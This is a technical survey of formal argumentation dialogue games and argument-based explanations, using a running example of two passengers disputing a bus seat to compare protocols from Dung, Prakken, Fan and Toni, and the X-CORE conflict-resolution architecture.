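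Traditionally, such a dialogue ends when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. A player can delay either outcome with endless challenges, as in van Veenen and Prakken's protocol, so the 2005 game has a current winner at every stage. If Belle has asked a question and Cadence has not answered it, Cadence is losing, even though she has retracted nothing. Whoever runs the dispute may stop it at any time and take the current winner as the result.

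In some games, the result depends on the listener's attitude to arguments. The persuasion protocol in Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge's *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues* begins with agent A asserting p. Agent B accepts p if its attitude allows, and otherwise asserts the opposite or challenges A to give grounds, which B then examines one by one. An agent that cannot make the required move concedes. A credulous agent accepts any claim backed by an argument. A cautious agent accepts the claim unless it can build a stronger argument for the opposite, and a sceptical agent accepts it only if the argument survives every attack the agent knows of. Winning against a credulous listener therefore proves only that the winner had an argument. In a dispute over a seat, the rules of the game have to set how strong a winning argument must be, which this protocol leaves to the listener.

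### Jakobovits and Vermeir's game

*Dialectic semantics for argumentation frameworks* (Jakobovits and Vermeir, 1999) presents a game in which the players only state arguments that attack each other. Most later work on resource disputes with shared priority rules uses Raymond and colleagues' version of this game.

The game starts from an argumentation framework (A, R). A position is a conflict-free set of arguments from A, and one position attacks another if any argument in the first attacks any argument in the second. A move is a pair made up of a player and a position. A dialogue is a sequence of moves that obeys five rules:

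1. The proponent moves first.
2. The players take turns.
3. Each position attacks the one before it.
4. No player states the same position twice.
5. Each position is legal, given everything stated so far.

A legal-move function φ settles what the fifth rule permits. If P is the set of all positions, Y₀, …, Yᵢ are the positions stated so far, and Y→ stands for all the positions that Y attacks, then

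φ(Y₀, …, Yᵢ) = P \ ({X : X attacks X} ∪ Y₀→ ∪ … ∪ Yᵢ→).

This removes positions that are self-defeating, because they attack themselves, or useless, because something already said attacks them. A player wins by stating a position that the other player cannot attack with any legal position.

The game has two versions. In one, each position holds a single argument, and in the other, a player may state several at once. In the single-argument version, the original dispute over the seat again goes from the claim c to Belle's age a to Cadence's illness h, and Cadence wins because nothing attacks h.

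The ban on useless moves makes the fourth rule unnecessary, because the reply to any argument X attacks X and so makes it useless from then on. On a finite graph the players must therefore run out of positions, so somebody always wins, even when the dispute is a tie. In the earlier variant, Cadence's bad knee, k, and Belle's bad back, b, attack each other. If Cadence opens with k, then b is useless, because k attacks it, and Cadence wins. If Belle opens with b, Belle wins. Whoever speaks first wins every such tie, although the grounded extension contains neither argument.

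The ban on self-defeating moves also makes the game depart from Dung's semantics. Suppose Belle's only objection is that nobody on this bus tells the truth about what they need. That objection undermines itself, so she may not state it, and Cadence wins unopposed. In Dung's theory, the objection belongs to no admissible set, but it still keeps Cadence's claim out of every admissible set because nothing except the objection itself attacks it. Letting Cadence have the seat is surely more sensible, but it means that a win in this game does not guarantee that a claim belongs to the grounded extension, or even to a preferred one.

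### What a winning strategy proves

A game with a slightly different rule about legal replies matches grounded semantics exactly. Dung published it in 1994, Prakken and Sartor reworked it in 1997, and Prakken (2001) describes it in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*. The opponent may reply with any argument that attacks the proponent's last one. The proponent must reply with an argument that attacks the opponent's last one and is not attacked by it, and may not repeat an argument. These rules put the burden of proof on the proponent, since the opponent needs only to raise a doubt.

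A strategy for the proponent is a plan that fixes one reply to every legal move the opponent might make. Drawn out, it is a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice. The strategy wins if every branch ends with a move by the proponent. The result is then:

*If each argument has finitely many attackers, an argument x belongs to the grounded extension if and only if the proponent has a winning strategy in the game that opens with x.*

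The step from a winning strategy to membership holds even without the condition on attackers.

Members of the grounded extension can win because each enters the extension at some round of the construction described earlier, starting with the unattacked arguments in round one. If the opponent attacks an argument from round five, some argument from round four or earlier attacks the attacker, and the proponent replies with the earliest such argument. The opponent's argument cannot attack this reply, because then a still earlier argument would attack the opponent's argument, and the proponent would have chosen that one. Each reply comes from an earlier round than the argument it defends, so the opponent eventually faces an argument that nothing attacks. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (2026) uses the same descent through the rounds in its proofs about newer games.

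This game gives the result the semantics requires for knee against back. Cadence opens with k and Belle replies with b. Cadence's only attack on b is k, which b also attacks, so Cadence loses. Belle would lose in the same way if she opened.

Other reply rules match other semantics. If the proponent may defend k by repeating k, a winning strategy shows only that k belongs to some admissible set. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) defines a stricter, "ideal" strategy, which also requires that none of the opponent's arguments has an admissible winning strategy. Cadence's knee argument fails this test because Belle's back argument could be defended just as well. A designer who chooses which replies are legal therefore also chooses the semantics, and so what a win proves. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) includes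 a case where the proponent should win under credulous acceptance and lose under the grounded semantics.

Some accepted arguments cannot be proved in Dung's game. In the example of the bag on the seat, the argument that the owner must move it, m, was in every preferred extension but not in the grounded one. If a proponent opens with m, the opponent replies that nobody should have the seat, the proponent answers with Cadence's knee, and the opponent answers with Belle's back. The proponent then has no move left, although the bag has to move whoever gets the seat. *On sceptical vs credulous acceptance for abstract argument systems* describes membership of every preferred extension as harder to prove, and notes that most games of this type test whether an argument is in at least one extension.

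### One line of play

All these results concern strategies, which cover every reply the opponent might make. But Belle and Cadence have only one conversation, in which Belle makes one reply and sees what follows.

Suppose Belle also has a reservation for the seat, which gives her a second argument, r. Under the shared rules, a reservation defeats a claim to the seat, and illness does not defeat a reservation. Cadence's illness, h, defeats only Belle's argument from age, a. Everyone is telling the truth. The graph has four arguments, with R = {(a, c), (r, c), (h, a)}.

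Nothing attacks h or r, so both enter the grounded extension in the first round. Argument c stays out because r attacks it, and Belle should therefore get the seat.

If Belle replies to the claim with her reservation, Cadence has no answer and Belle wins. If Belle replies with her age, Cadence states her illness. Belle must now attack the illness, which a reservation does not do. She has no legal move and loses a seat that is hers under rules both of them accept, even though neither of them lied or broke a rule.

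The same thing happens in Dung's game and in Jakobovits and Vermeir's. The theorem still holds, because Cadence has no winning strategy and won only because Belle made a poor choice. A single line of play settles the question only if the loser had no alternative at any of their turns. The line where Belle plays her reservation settles it, since Cadence loses and had no other reply. The line where Belle plays her age doesn't, because she could have played her reservation instead.

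Belle loses if she states both reasons at once, as the multiple-argument version of Jakobovits and Vermeir's game allows. Her position is then {a, r}, and Cadence's argument from illness attacks the whole position because it attacks a, Belle's age. Belle must attack the illness argument and cannot, so she loses her reservation argument too. In that game, adding a weak reason to a strong one is worse than giving the strong one alone.

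Belle should therefore open with an argument that nothing can defeat. If both passengers know the whole ranking, she can find one without knowing anything about Cadence's health, because the rules show that illness defeats age and that nothing defeats a reservation. If she does not know the ranking, the two reasons look equally good to her, and the outcome depends on her guess.

Cadence benefits from saying little. Suppose she opens with her claim and her illness together, {c, h}. Belle then cannot use her age, or any position that includes it, because the illness already attacks it. Her only legal reply is the reservation, which wins her the game. If Cadence instead holds back her illness until Belle has committed herself, Belle has a chance to make a mistake. The game therefore rewards a proponent for withholding a true and relevant reason.

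### Returning to an earlier move

The obvious remedy is to let Belle try again. Prakken illustrates it with another quarrel between Paul and Olga, over whose car is safer. Paul says his is safer because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul cites a scientific study that found cars with airbags safer, and adds that such studies are more reliable than newspaper reports. Olga admits that his argument is stronger, but then objects to his opening argument on the ground that his car has a much higher top speed. If the rules had allowed her only one reply to each move, she would have lost when he cited the study.

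Prakken grants that games with a single reply are quick and force players to lead with their best argument, but one mistake can be fatal to a player who had a winning strategy. He also found a less obvious problem, which arises because people bring up new facts as they argue. Suppose Belle argues from her age, and Cadence replies that she has just had an operation and is going to the clinic at the next stop. If the shared rules give no priority to anyone travelling one stop, Cadence's reply gives Belle a new objection to Cadence's claim, but Belle has already used up her reply. She could not have avoided this by playing more carefully, because the objection did not exist when it was her turn.

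Prakken defines two properties for judging such games. A game is sound if, whenever the proponent wins, the opening argument is provable from what the players have said. It is fair if, whenever the opening argument is provable from what they have said, the proponent can go on to win as long as nobody adds new information. The clinic example shows that games with one reply per move can be unsound. Games that let players go back only within their current line of argument can be unfair. In Prakken's example, the opponent ends by stating an argument that defeats one of the opponent's own earlier arguments, in a line that both players have since left. The proponent could win by using it there, but the rules do not allow a return to that line.

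His solution is to let players return to any earlier move, but a new move is legal only if it changes the status of the opening move. A move is *in* if every reply to it is *out*, and *out* if at least one reply is in, so a move with no replies is in. In the four-argument example, the dispute runs as follows.

| Move | Reply to | Status of Cadence's claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence: the claim, c | – | in |
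| Belle: age, a | c | out |
| Cadence: illness, h | a | in |
| Belle: reservation, r | c | out |

Cadence has no argument against the reservation, so Belle wins, as she should. Prakken calls games of this kind liberal disputes and proves that they are all sound and fair, though fairness here covers only claims that the proponent can prove with a finite number of lines. He accepts that players who jump between branches may argue in a less orderly way, as a tradeoff for fairness.

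Several other researchers had adopted a simpler method, which ignores the course of the dispute, collects everything the players said and computes which arguments stand. Prakken objects that this does the work twice and that the people using such a system may not follow the computation. He also objects on philosophical grounds that if only the collected statements count, there is no reason to have rules of reply. The simpler method would not help Belle either. If the conversation stops after Cadence's illness is mentioned, the reservation is not among the statements, and Cadence gets the seat.

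The fuller game of 2005, with its questions and concessions, needs stronger conditions. Prakken proves that the proponent is the current winner exactly when the arguments that have survived challenge justify the claim under grounded semantics. The proof applies to finite dialogues in which nobody has surrendered anything and the players have stated every relevant argument that follows from their combined statements. He calls this last condition "quite a strong property", since nothing stops a player from overlooking a winning argument. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) gives similar conditions for dialogues in which speakers leave parts of their arguments unsaid. The outcome matches the graph if the participants are sensible and honest and make every move open to them.

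Extra rules that look harmless can undo fairness, such as the natural requirement that each player keep their commitments consistent. Prakken constructs a dialogue in which this rule stops the proponent from stating the winning argument because it contradicts something the proponent said earlier. The proponent cannot retract the earlier statement either, because doing so would no longer affect the result.

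Dialogue games also differ in whether a player may raise several objections in one turn. Under Prakken's strictest rule, the turn passes as soon as a player has changed the status of the opening move, so Belle would have to wait before adding her reservation. A looser version, which he thinks suits parliamentary debate, lets her state her age and then her reservation, and Cadence must answer both. In Jakobovits and Vermeir's multiple-argument game, by contrast, answering one of them was enough.

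### The transcript as an explanation

When players cannot go back to earlier moves, they leave a tidy transcript, such as a claim, then age, then illness. Each statement in it is true, but if Belle holds a reservation, the transcript is a wrong explanation of why Cadence should have the seat, and a reader cannot tell this from the transcript alone.

Suppose instead that Belle's reservation was for the previous day, and that Cadence could have pointed this out with an argument, t, which attacks r. Cadence's claim now belongs to the grounded extension, since she has an answer to everything Belle might say. If Belle replies with her age, the transcript is again claim, age, illness, even though Cadence deserved to win this dispute and not the earlier one.

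To justify Cadence's claim in full, a system would have to show her strategy, in which illness answers age and the lapsed date answers the reservation. This takes five arguments instead of three, and the number grows with every objection the rules recognise, even those Belle didn't think of. To justify her refusal in the original case, Belle needs to state only the reservation, because one unanswerable objection is enough to defeat a claim.

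## Explanations defined from arguments, from 2011

Nobody on the bus can lay out Cadence's whole strategy, because that requires knowing every objection and every answer to it. Belle knows her own age and bookings, Cadence knows her own health, and each may have read rules that the other has not. Starting in 2011, Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni, then both at Imperial College London, designed dialogues in which two agents build arguments from what each knows. They later defined which of those arguments explain the outcome.

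### Building an argument together

Their dialogues use assumption-based argumentation (ABA), whose frameworks contain rules, assumptions and contraries. A rule s₀ ← s₁, …, sₘ means that s₀ holds if s₁ to sₘ all hold, and a rule with nothing after the arrow states a fact. An assumption is a statement that an agent may rely on until someone makes a case against it, and its contraries are the statements that would defeat it. An argument is a chain of rules leading from a set of assumptions to a claim. Attacks follow from the content of the arguments, since one argument attacks another if its claim is a contrary of an assumption the other uses.

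Suppose the bus company puts anyone who has had an operation in the past month ahead of older passengers. Belle knows this rule but not that Cadence has just had an operation, and Cadence has never read the rule. Neither can argue alone that Cadence has priority, but in an ABA dialogue Belle can state the rule and Cadence can add the fact. Each utterance contributes a claim, a rule, an assumption or a contrary, and refers to the earlier utterance it builds on. An agent passes if it has nothing to add or would rather not say what it knows.

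Fan and Toni (2011), in *Conflict resolution with argumentation dialogues*, apply the idea to two friends who have one film night and want different films. Jenny wants *Terminator* because she finds action films fun. Amy wants *The Lord of the Rings* because she finds fantasy films fun, and she knows from the trailer that it is also an action film. Each friend has concession rules, which hold facts and the desires she could give up, and non-concession rules, which hold the desires she will not give up. The friends hold two dialogues about each film. In the first, Jenny argues that the film suits her, and Amy may contribute only her concession rules, so Amy's own taste cannot rule out the film at this stage. They then swap roles. *Terminator* passes Jenny's dialogue but fails Amy's. *The Lord of the Rings* passes both, because what Amy learned from the trailer gives Jenny a reason to want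 it.

Fan and Toni prove that the friends have a resolution whenever such a sequence of dialogues ends with a film that passes both. As with the nail and the screw, the method works by finding an option that suits everyone. Belle and Cadence have no such option, because there is no second seat.

### What a successful dialogue guarantees

Fan and Toni (2014), in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*, worked out what a dialogue of this kind proves. As the agents talk, their utterances build a debate tree with the disputed claim at its root. Each node is labelled P for the proponent's side or O for the opponent's. A rule's conditions go below the statement it supports, with the same label. A contrary goes below the assumption it denies, with the opposite label. Either agent may add to either side, because the labels don't identify speakers.

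Their running example adapts the film *Twelve Angry Men*. One juror claims that a boy on trial for murder is innocent. Another adds the rule that he is innocent if nobody has proven him guilty, and the first juror assumes that nobody has. The first juror then helps the opposing side by supplying the rule that the evidence proves guilt if the first witness is believable. Later the jurors add the same rule for the second witness. They object that the second witness contradicts the first, and that the second has poor eyesight. The tree is complete after fourteen contributions and two passes. Both objections rest on facts alone, with no assumptions to attack, so the claim of innocence belongs to the grounded extension.

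Fan and Toni prove that the claim always belongs to the grounded extension if the dialogue meets four conditions:

- The proponent's side has one argument for the claim and one reply to each opposing argument.
- If a statement already made is also relevant elsewhere in the tree, an agent repeats it there.
- The proponent's side has finished its own arguments and answered every finished argument against it.
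- The proponent's side never relies on an assumption that it also attacks.

Because agents must repeat relevant statements, neither can win a tie just by speaking last. When Cadence's bad knee and Belle's bad back attack each other, every mention of the knee calls for another mention of the back, so Cadence never gets the last word. Fan and Toni also describe a protocol that shortens dialogues by barring agents from using the same argument against the same assumption twice. Under that protocol Cadence can win with her knee, and the theorem guarantees only that her claim belongs to an admissible set.

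Real conversations seldom keep to one line of support, since a claimant may start with a poor reason and move to a better one. Fan and Toni handle this by splitting the dialogue into a debate forest, a set of debate trees that each have a single line of support. The claimant needs only one good tree, so a bad opening reason does no harm, whereas Belle lost the seat because of a bad reply in the games that allow only one.

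All these guarantees cover only what the agents have said, because Fan and Toni apply the semantics to a framework made up of the rules, assumptions and contraries uttered in the dialogue. An agent may withhold a rule or invent one. Even honest agents can miss an objection, as the two jurors do. They discredit the first witness by citing the second, then discredit the second for her eyesight. Neither juror objects that a witness who sees badly is a poor reason to doubt another, so the framework lacks that objection and the claim stands.

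In *Dialogical Two-Agent Decision Making with Assumption-based Argumentation* (2014), Fan, Toni and colleagues require two agents to disclose everything relevant that they know. The agents choose among options, and an option counts as good if it meets every goal that any of the options meets. Given this disclosure, Fan and colleagues prove that an option is good by the agents' combined knowledge exactly when a dialogue in its favour succeeds.

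Agents that combine their knowledge must settle disagreements. In the team's example, two agents looking for a room in London disagree on whether £70 is cheap, and the agent with the higher public trust score prevails. The team also gives three methods that don't use trust scores. The agents can accept what both believe, what either believes, or what one believes and the other does not deny. The choice would matter on the bus, where Cadence cannot confirm anything Belle says about her own health. Belle's statements would be rejected if both agents had to believe them, but accepted if Cadence only had to not deny them.

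Full disclosure also produces long dialogues. In a test with two simulated hospitals choosing the most relevant of eleven medical papers for a patient, the agents needed 1,372 utterances for one patient and 1,258 for another. With 32 papers, they needed 6,929 and 5,514. The program took well under a second each time, but no doctor would accept several thousand utterances as an explanation, so someone has to select the ones that matter.

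### Which arguments explain a claim

Dung's semantics pick out acceptable sets of arguments, but a set may contain many arguments irrelevant to the claim in question. Fan and Toni (2015) illustrate this in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* with a choice between student accommodation and two hotels. The student accommodation is the only cheap option, which is a reason to choose it. The framework also contains the true and undisputed statement that London has good public transport, which belongs to the grounded extension but does not help to explain the choice.

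To leave such statements out, Fan and Toni define a relation between single arguments. They call it "defends", and the name r-defends, with r for "related", keeps it apart from Dung's notion of a set that defends an argument. An argument X r-defends Y if at least one of these holds:

1. X = Y.
2. X attacks some argument Z, and Z attacks Y.
3. X r-defends some argument Z, and Z r-defends Y.

A set S r-defends Y if every member of S r-defends Y. S is related admissible if it is admissible and contains some argument X, called its topic, that S r-defends. An explanation of X is a related admissible set with X as its topic.

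An argument can have several explanations, which Fan and Toni classify by number of members and by inclusion. A minimal explanation has the fewest members and a maximal explanation has the most. A compact explanation contains no smaller explanation, and a verbose explanation is not contained in any larger one. Every minimal explanation is compact and every maximal one is verbose, but a compact explanation need not be minimal, nor a verbose one maximal.

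A graph with six arguments illustrates all four kinds. Suppose that Cadence is ill and has also booked the seat.

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cadence should have the seat | – |
| b | Belle is older | a |
| d | Cadence is seriously ill | b |
| e | Cadence has booked the seat | b |
| x | The booking was for yesterday | e |
| y | Yesterday's bus did not run, and the company is honouring its bookings today | x |

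Arguments d and e r-defend a, because each attacks b, which attacks a. Argument y attacks x, which attacks e, so y r-defends e and therefore also a. Arguments b and x do not r-defend a. An explanation of a must consist of a with any, all or none of d, e and y, which leaves eight sets to check.

| Set | Admissible | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | no, it has no answer to b | – |
| {a, d} | yes | minimal and compact |
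| {a, e} | no, it has no answer to x | – |
| {a, y} | no, it has no answer to b | – |
| {a, d, e} | no, it has no answer to x | – |
| {a, d, y} | yes | none of the four |
| {a, e, y} | yes | compact |
| {a, d, e, y} | yes | maximal and verbose |

Under {a, d}, Cadence gets the seat because she is ill. Under {a, e, y}, she gets it because she has a booking and the booking is still valid. The second explanation is longer, but it is compact because removing either reason would leave an objection unanswered. The verbose explanation includes every reason.

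The set {a, d, y} is an odd explanation because it justifies the claim by Cadence's illness and then adds that the company is honouring yesterday's bookings, without mentioning that Cadence has one. The definition allows y because y defends e, and it does not require the set to include e. A designer who wants explanations people can follow should therefore use compact or verbose ones, or build them from dispute trees.

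A dispute tree starts from the claim, lists every attack on it, gives one reply to each attack, lists every attack on those replies, and so on. If a tree answers every attack and uses no argument on both sides, the proponent's arguments in it form an explanation. The bus example has two such trees. One runs from a through b to d and produces {a, d}, and the other runs from a through b, e and x to y and produces {a, e, y}. Fan and Toni prove that the smallest trees always yield the minimal and compact explanations, and that combining compatible trees yields the maximal and verbose ones. No tree or combination of trees produces {a, d, y}.

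Trees also show what the reasons were answering. A reader who sees only the set {a, e, y} has to guess this, because the set does not contain Belle's age or the date on the booking. Fan and Toni accept that trees may be more comprehensive but prefer sets as a more direct answer to why an argument is accepted.

An explanation in this sense does not settle a dispute, because every argument in some admissible set has one. When the knee argument (k) and the back argument (b) attack each other, {k} explains why Cadence should have the seat and {b} explains why Belle should. Fan and Toni leave a version based on the grounded extension to later work. Until a system has such a version, it should compute the winner by the grounded semantics and then look for an explanation of the winner's claim.

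*Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) distinguishes explanations that are enough for a claim to be accepted from those that its acceptance requires. Cadence's illness is enough to answer Belle, but it is not necessary, because the booking would still entitle Cadence to the seat if Belle showed that Cadence was well.

### Explaining a defeat

Belle is more likely than Cadence to ask for an explanation, because her claim failed and she wants to know why. The 2015 definition covers only acceptable arguments. *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments*, a companion paper by Fan and Toni, explains failure in two ways, one based on arguments and the other on attacks. On the bus, Belle could blame Cadence's illness or the rule that lets illness defeat age. She might dispute the illness with Cadence, but she would need the bus company to change the rule.

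*Abduction and Dialogical Proof in Argumentation and Logic Programming* (Booth, Gabbay and colleagues, 2014) explains a claim by what would have to change for it to be accepted. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The model consists of the current graph F and a set I of alternative graphs, which may add or remove arguments and attacks. A graph in I explains sceptical support for a claim if the claim belongs to that graph's grounded extension.

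The search for such a graph is a dialogue in which the proponent may make hypothetical moves. The opponent raises every attack that appears in any of the graphs. The proponent answers each one by supposing either that some argument attacks the attacker or that the opponent's attack does not hold. Each supposition removes the graphs in which it is false. If at least one graph is left when the opponent runs out of attacks, the proponent wins, and the remaining graphs are the explanations. Booth and colleagues prove that the dialogues find all the explanations of this kind and nothing else.

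Suppose Belle's reservation, r, has defeated Cadence's claim, c, and Cadence asks what would have changed the result. Let I contain the present graph, one in which the reservation has expired, and one in which Belle has no reservation. The opponent says that r attacks c. If the proponent supposes that an expired date attacks r, only the graph with the expired reservation is left. If the proponent supposes that r does not attack c, only the graph without a reservation is left. Cadence therefore learns that she would have had the seat if Belle's reservation had expired or had never existed, and she can check for either.

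The explanations can only be as good as the alternatives someone chooses to consider. Booth and colleagues leave a preference for small changes over large ones to future work. Without one, "if you had been the only passenger" is as good an explanation as "if the reservation had expired". Booth and colleagues do require each change to apply as a whole, so if several of Belle's arguments depend on her being eighty, a graph in which she is forty must omit all of them.

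### Plans under rules and contradictory records

An agent may also have to explain how it divided its own time. *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2016) models an agent with goals and with norms that oblige it to act or forbid it from acting. Each possible plan gets its own graph, with an argument for the plan, one for every goal and one for every norm that the plan triggers. The arguments for goals the plan misses and norms it breaks attack the plan's argument. Arguments for goals and norms that cannot be satisfied together attack each other, unless the agent prefers the goal or norm under attack. A plan is justified if its argument belongs to at least one preferred extension.

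In one example, an employee wants to submit a report, obtain a certificate and go on strike. The employee cannot both submit the report and strike, since submitting it means going to the office. One plan is to submit the report and get the certificate, but getting the certificate includes an interview that clashes with a compulsory meeting. Breaking the duty to attend the meeting is an attack on the plan, answered by the higher-ranked duty to attend the interview. Missing the strike is another attack, answered by the goal of submitting the report. The agent can give these answers in a Socratic dialogue, in which a questioner tries to make the plan's defender contradict itself.

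When several plans are justified, Shams and colleagues rank them. If there are too few preferences to decide the ranking, they favour the plan that meets the most goals and, among equals, the one that breaks the fewest norms. In the example, this rules out a justified plan that also breaks a ban on visiting the office during maternity leave, and leaves a tie between submitting the report and going on strike. The graphs don't include this counting, so the dialogue can show why a plan is justified, but a manager who asks why the agent chose it over another justified plan also needs the counts.

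When a dispute depends on records, those records may contradict each other. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* gives the example of a university database that lists Victor both as the teacher of a graduate course and as a teaching assistant on an undergraduate one. Its rules make anyone who teaches a graduate course a full professor, and therefore a researcher, but forbid teaching assistants to be researchers or lecturers. Existing methods answer whether Victor is a researcher with two sets of facts, one supporting the answer and one contradicting it. These sets leave out the steps between the facts and the conclusion. They also leave out a record that lists Victor as teaching the undergraduate course, which makes him a lecturer and so casts doubt on his being an assistant.

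In the dialogue, the proponent argues that Victor is a researcher because he is a professor, and that he is a professor because he teaches a graduate course. The opponent replies that Victor is a teaching assistant, the proponent answers that he must be a lecturer, and the opponent concedes. Since someone could defend the view that Victor is not a researcher equally well, the system reports only that he is possibly one.

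The same model lets several arguments attack another one jointly, which the earlier ABA dialogues did not. Disputes over scarce resources often need this. If a bus has two wheelchair spaces and three people want them, any two of the claims are compatible, but all three together are not. A graph whose arrows run only from one argument to another cannot record that directly.

### The graph or the transcript

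An explanation can come from the whole graph, as in the 2015 definition, or from the record of what the parties said, as in the later architecture of Raymond and colleagues. In the six-argument example, the two sources give matching explanations. Belle's side never has more than one objection available, so Cadence's side of the transcript is {a, d} if she answers with her illness and {a, e, y} if she relies on her booking. Both sets are compact explanations.

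An explanation drawn from the dialogue can differ from one drawn from the whole argument graph when the loser had a choice of arguments. For example, Belle might hold a reservation but argue from her age instead, and lose to Cadence. Cadence's claim then has no explanation in the whole graph, because no argument there answers the reservation, so a system that checked the graph would detect the mistake.

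The graph also covers objections that the loser thinks of later, and it lets the system answer "what if" questions and choose between a short explanation and a full one. However, somebody has to hold all the facts about everyone, including the illness that Belle did not want to mention on a crowded bus. An explanation drawn from the graph may also cite reasons that nobody raised and that did not affect the result.

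Neither complaint applies to the transcript. Both parties heard everything in it, so it discloses nothing further. It is usually short, and it contains the answer to the objection that the loser actually made. The framework drawn from a dialogue lies between the two, because it includes only what the parties said but evaluates all of it together.

If the dialogue decided who got the seat, the transcript is the accurate account of why, and the graph can be used to check whether the decision was right. A system whose decisions people can appeal needs both. For a decision that nobody can reopen, such as which car crossed a junction first, the transcript is probably enough.

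### Paying agents to be candid

Full disclosure brings the transcript closer to the graph, but an agent may do better by withholding information. *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2016) uses mechanism design, the branch of game theory that sets rules and rewards so that self-interested agents behave as the designer wants. In its example, a husband buys meat or fish for a dinner party and his wife buys red or white wine. Each knows only their own payoffs. The table gives both, with the husband's first.

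| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fish | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The couple can hold a dialogue to test whether a combination is best for both of them. Either can object by stating a preference for another combination, and the claim succeeds if neither objects. But either could hide an objection or invent one.

Fan and Toni borrow a remedy from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the claim succeeds, each agent receives their payoff from the combination. If it fails, each receives an "honesty reward" equal to their second-highest payoff in the game. Suppose the claim is for meat with red wine, which is worth 1 to the wife. She prefers fish with white, and if she says so, the claim fails and she receives her second-highest payoff, which is also 1, so she gains nothing by hiding the objection. If the reward were only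 half a point, she would do better to stay silent. An agent whose favourite combination is under discussion has no reason to invent an objection, because the favourite is worth more to them than the reward.

They prove that under this scheme, honestly disclosing everything relevant is the best strategy whatever the other agent does, but not if the reward is any lower. A weaker condition is that neither agent would gain by switching alone. Both meat with red wine and fish with white wine meet it, so the couple may learn each other's preferences and still not know which meal to cook.

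The scheme does not transfer easily to Belle and Cadence. The size of the reward depends on payoffs that are private in the model, so whoever sets it must learn them some other way. More importantly, when a claim fails in the dinner game, both agents get only the reward. When Cadence's claim fails, Belle gets the seat she wanted, so she has a reason to invent an objection. To keep her honest, the designer would have to reward her for conceding or check what she says.

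Fan and Toni also review other work on strategic argument. One line of research does not change the rewards but looks for attack graphs whose structure makes lying or withholding useless. Other work has shown that finding the best thing to say in a dialogue can be NP-complete. That difficulty gives honest agents little protection from calculating ones in a dispute on a bus, where Belle has perhaps four things she could say.

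## Priority rules as an argument graph that agents share, 2019 to 2020

In every version of the dispute over the seat, Belle and Cadence have known which reasons beat which. On a real bus, somebody would have to write that ranking down in a form that passengers could read and a program could apply. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond and colleagues, preprint 2019, final version 2020) describes an architecture for this called X-CORE, short for "explainable conflict resolution". Raymond and colleagues grant that it is not hard to make a program follow rules, but they wanted a written rulebook to correspond directly to an argumentation framework, so that a program that refuses to give way can cite the rule it relies on.

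### Turning a rulebook into a graph

A culture is a triple C = (A, R, K), where A is a set of arguments, R is the set of attacks between them, and K is the non-empty set of motions, the arguments an agent may use to claim a resource. Every agent in the system must share C.

The designer first writes each rule as an argument α and pairs it with a verifier function f_α, which takes an agent c and the present context z and returns true if α is true of c in z, and false otherwise. If α is "I am an ambulance", f_α returns true only for ambulances. A motion's verifier function always returns true, because any agent may ask. The designer then draws the attacks as arrows. Each rule that can defeat a claim has an arrow to the motion, and each overriding rule has an arrow to the rule it overrides.

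The agents use the same graph for every dispute, and the verifier functions pick out the arguments that apply to the current one. In one of the paper's examples, vehicle A crosses a junction on green and is about to collide with vehicle B, which has run the red light. Most highway codes exempt emergency vehicles from having to stop at the line. Both vehicles have that exemption in their graph, but B may invoke it only if it is an emergency vehicle. Otherwise, B is at fault.

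When two agents want the same resource, one states the motion and they play Jakobovits and Vermeir's game, with the added condition that every argument in a move must be true of the agent making it. Raymond and colleagues call a move that meets this condition a verified move. An agent with no verified reply left gives way, and the other takes the resource. X-CORE does not specify which of their true arguments agents should use, because some agents will be people, who cannot be programmed.

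In the final version of the paper, Raymond and colleagues suggest that writing rules one at a time could be easier than writing a single program for an entire code of rules. To change how the agents behave, a designer can add or remove an argument or redraw an arrow.

### Ambulances and fire engines

The smallest culture in the paper has three arguments, μ ("I have right of way"), α ("I am an ambulance") and β ("I am a fire engine"). Both α and β attack μ. A designer who wants ambulances to go first adds an arrow from α to β, and one who wants fire engines to go first adds an arrow from β to α. The table shows how a dispute between an ambulance and a fire engine goes under each culture, and under a third whose designer forgot the arrow.

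| Arrow between α and β | If the ambulance asks | If the fire engine asks |
|---|---|---|
| α attacks β | μ, β, α: the ambulance goes first | μ, α: the ambulance goes first |
| β attacks α | μ, β: the fire engine goes first | μ, α, β: the fire engine goes first |
| none | μ, β: the fire engine goes first | μ, α: the ambulance goes first |

In the first two rows, the same vehicle wins whichever one asks, so reversing one arrow reverses the norm. In the third row, the vehicle that asks loses, because the other replies with its own status and the asker has no argument that attacks that reply. Drawing both arrows would not help, because β would then attack α, and the game bars any argument that an earlier one attacks. In the tie between Cadence's knee and Belle's back, the first speaker won because she opened with a reason. Here the first speaker opens with only a request, so the other vehicle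 has the advantage.

Two ambulances have the same problem. Each can truthfully say "I am an ambulance", so whichever one asks to go first gets that reply and has no answer to it. If they take turns asking, each refuses the other.

### Rank against task

Raymond and colleagues tried X-CORE in a computer game called Busy Barracks, in which a person steers a military officer across a grid shared with eight programmed agents. The game was later used to study whether explanations help people. Its simplest rulebook gives you right of way if you outrank the other agent or, regardless of rank, if you are tasked and the other agent is not.

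Let a be the argument from rank and b the argument from task. Write c for the agent that states an argument and c̄ for its adversary. The verifier functions are:

- f_a(c, c̄) is true if rank(c) > rank(c̄), and false otherwise.
- f_b(c, c̄) is true if c is tasked and c̄ is not, and false otherwise.

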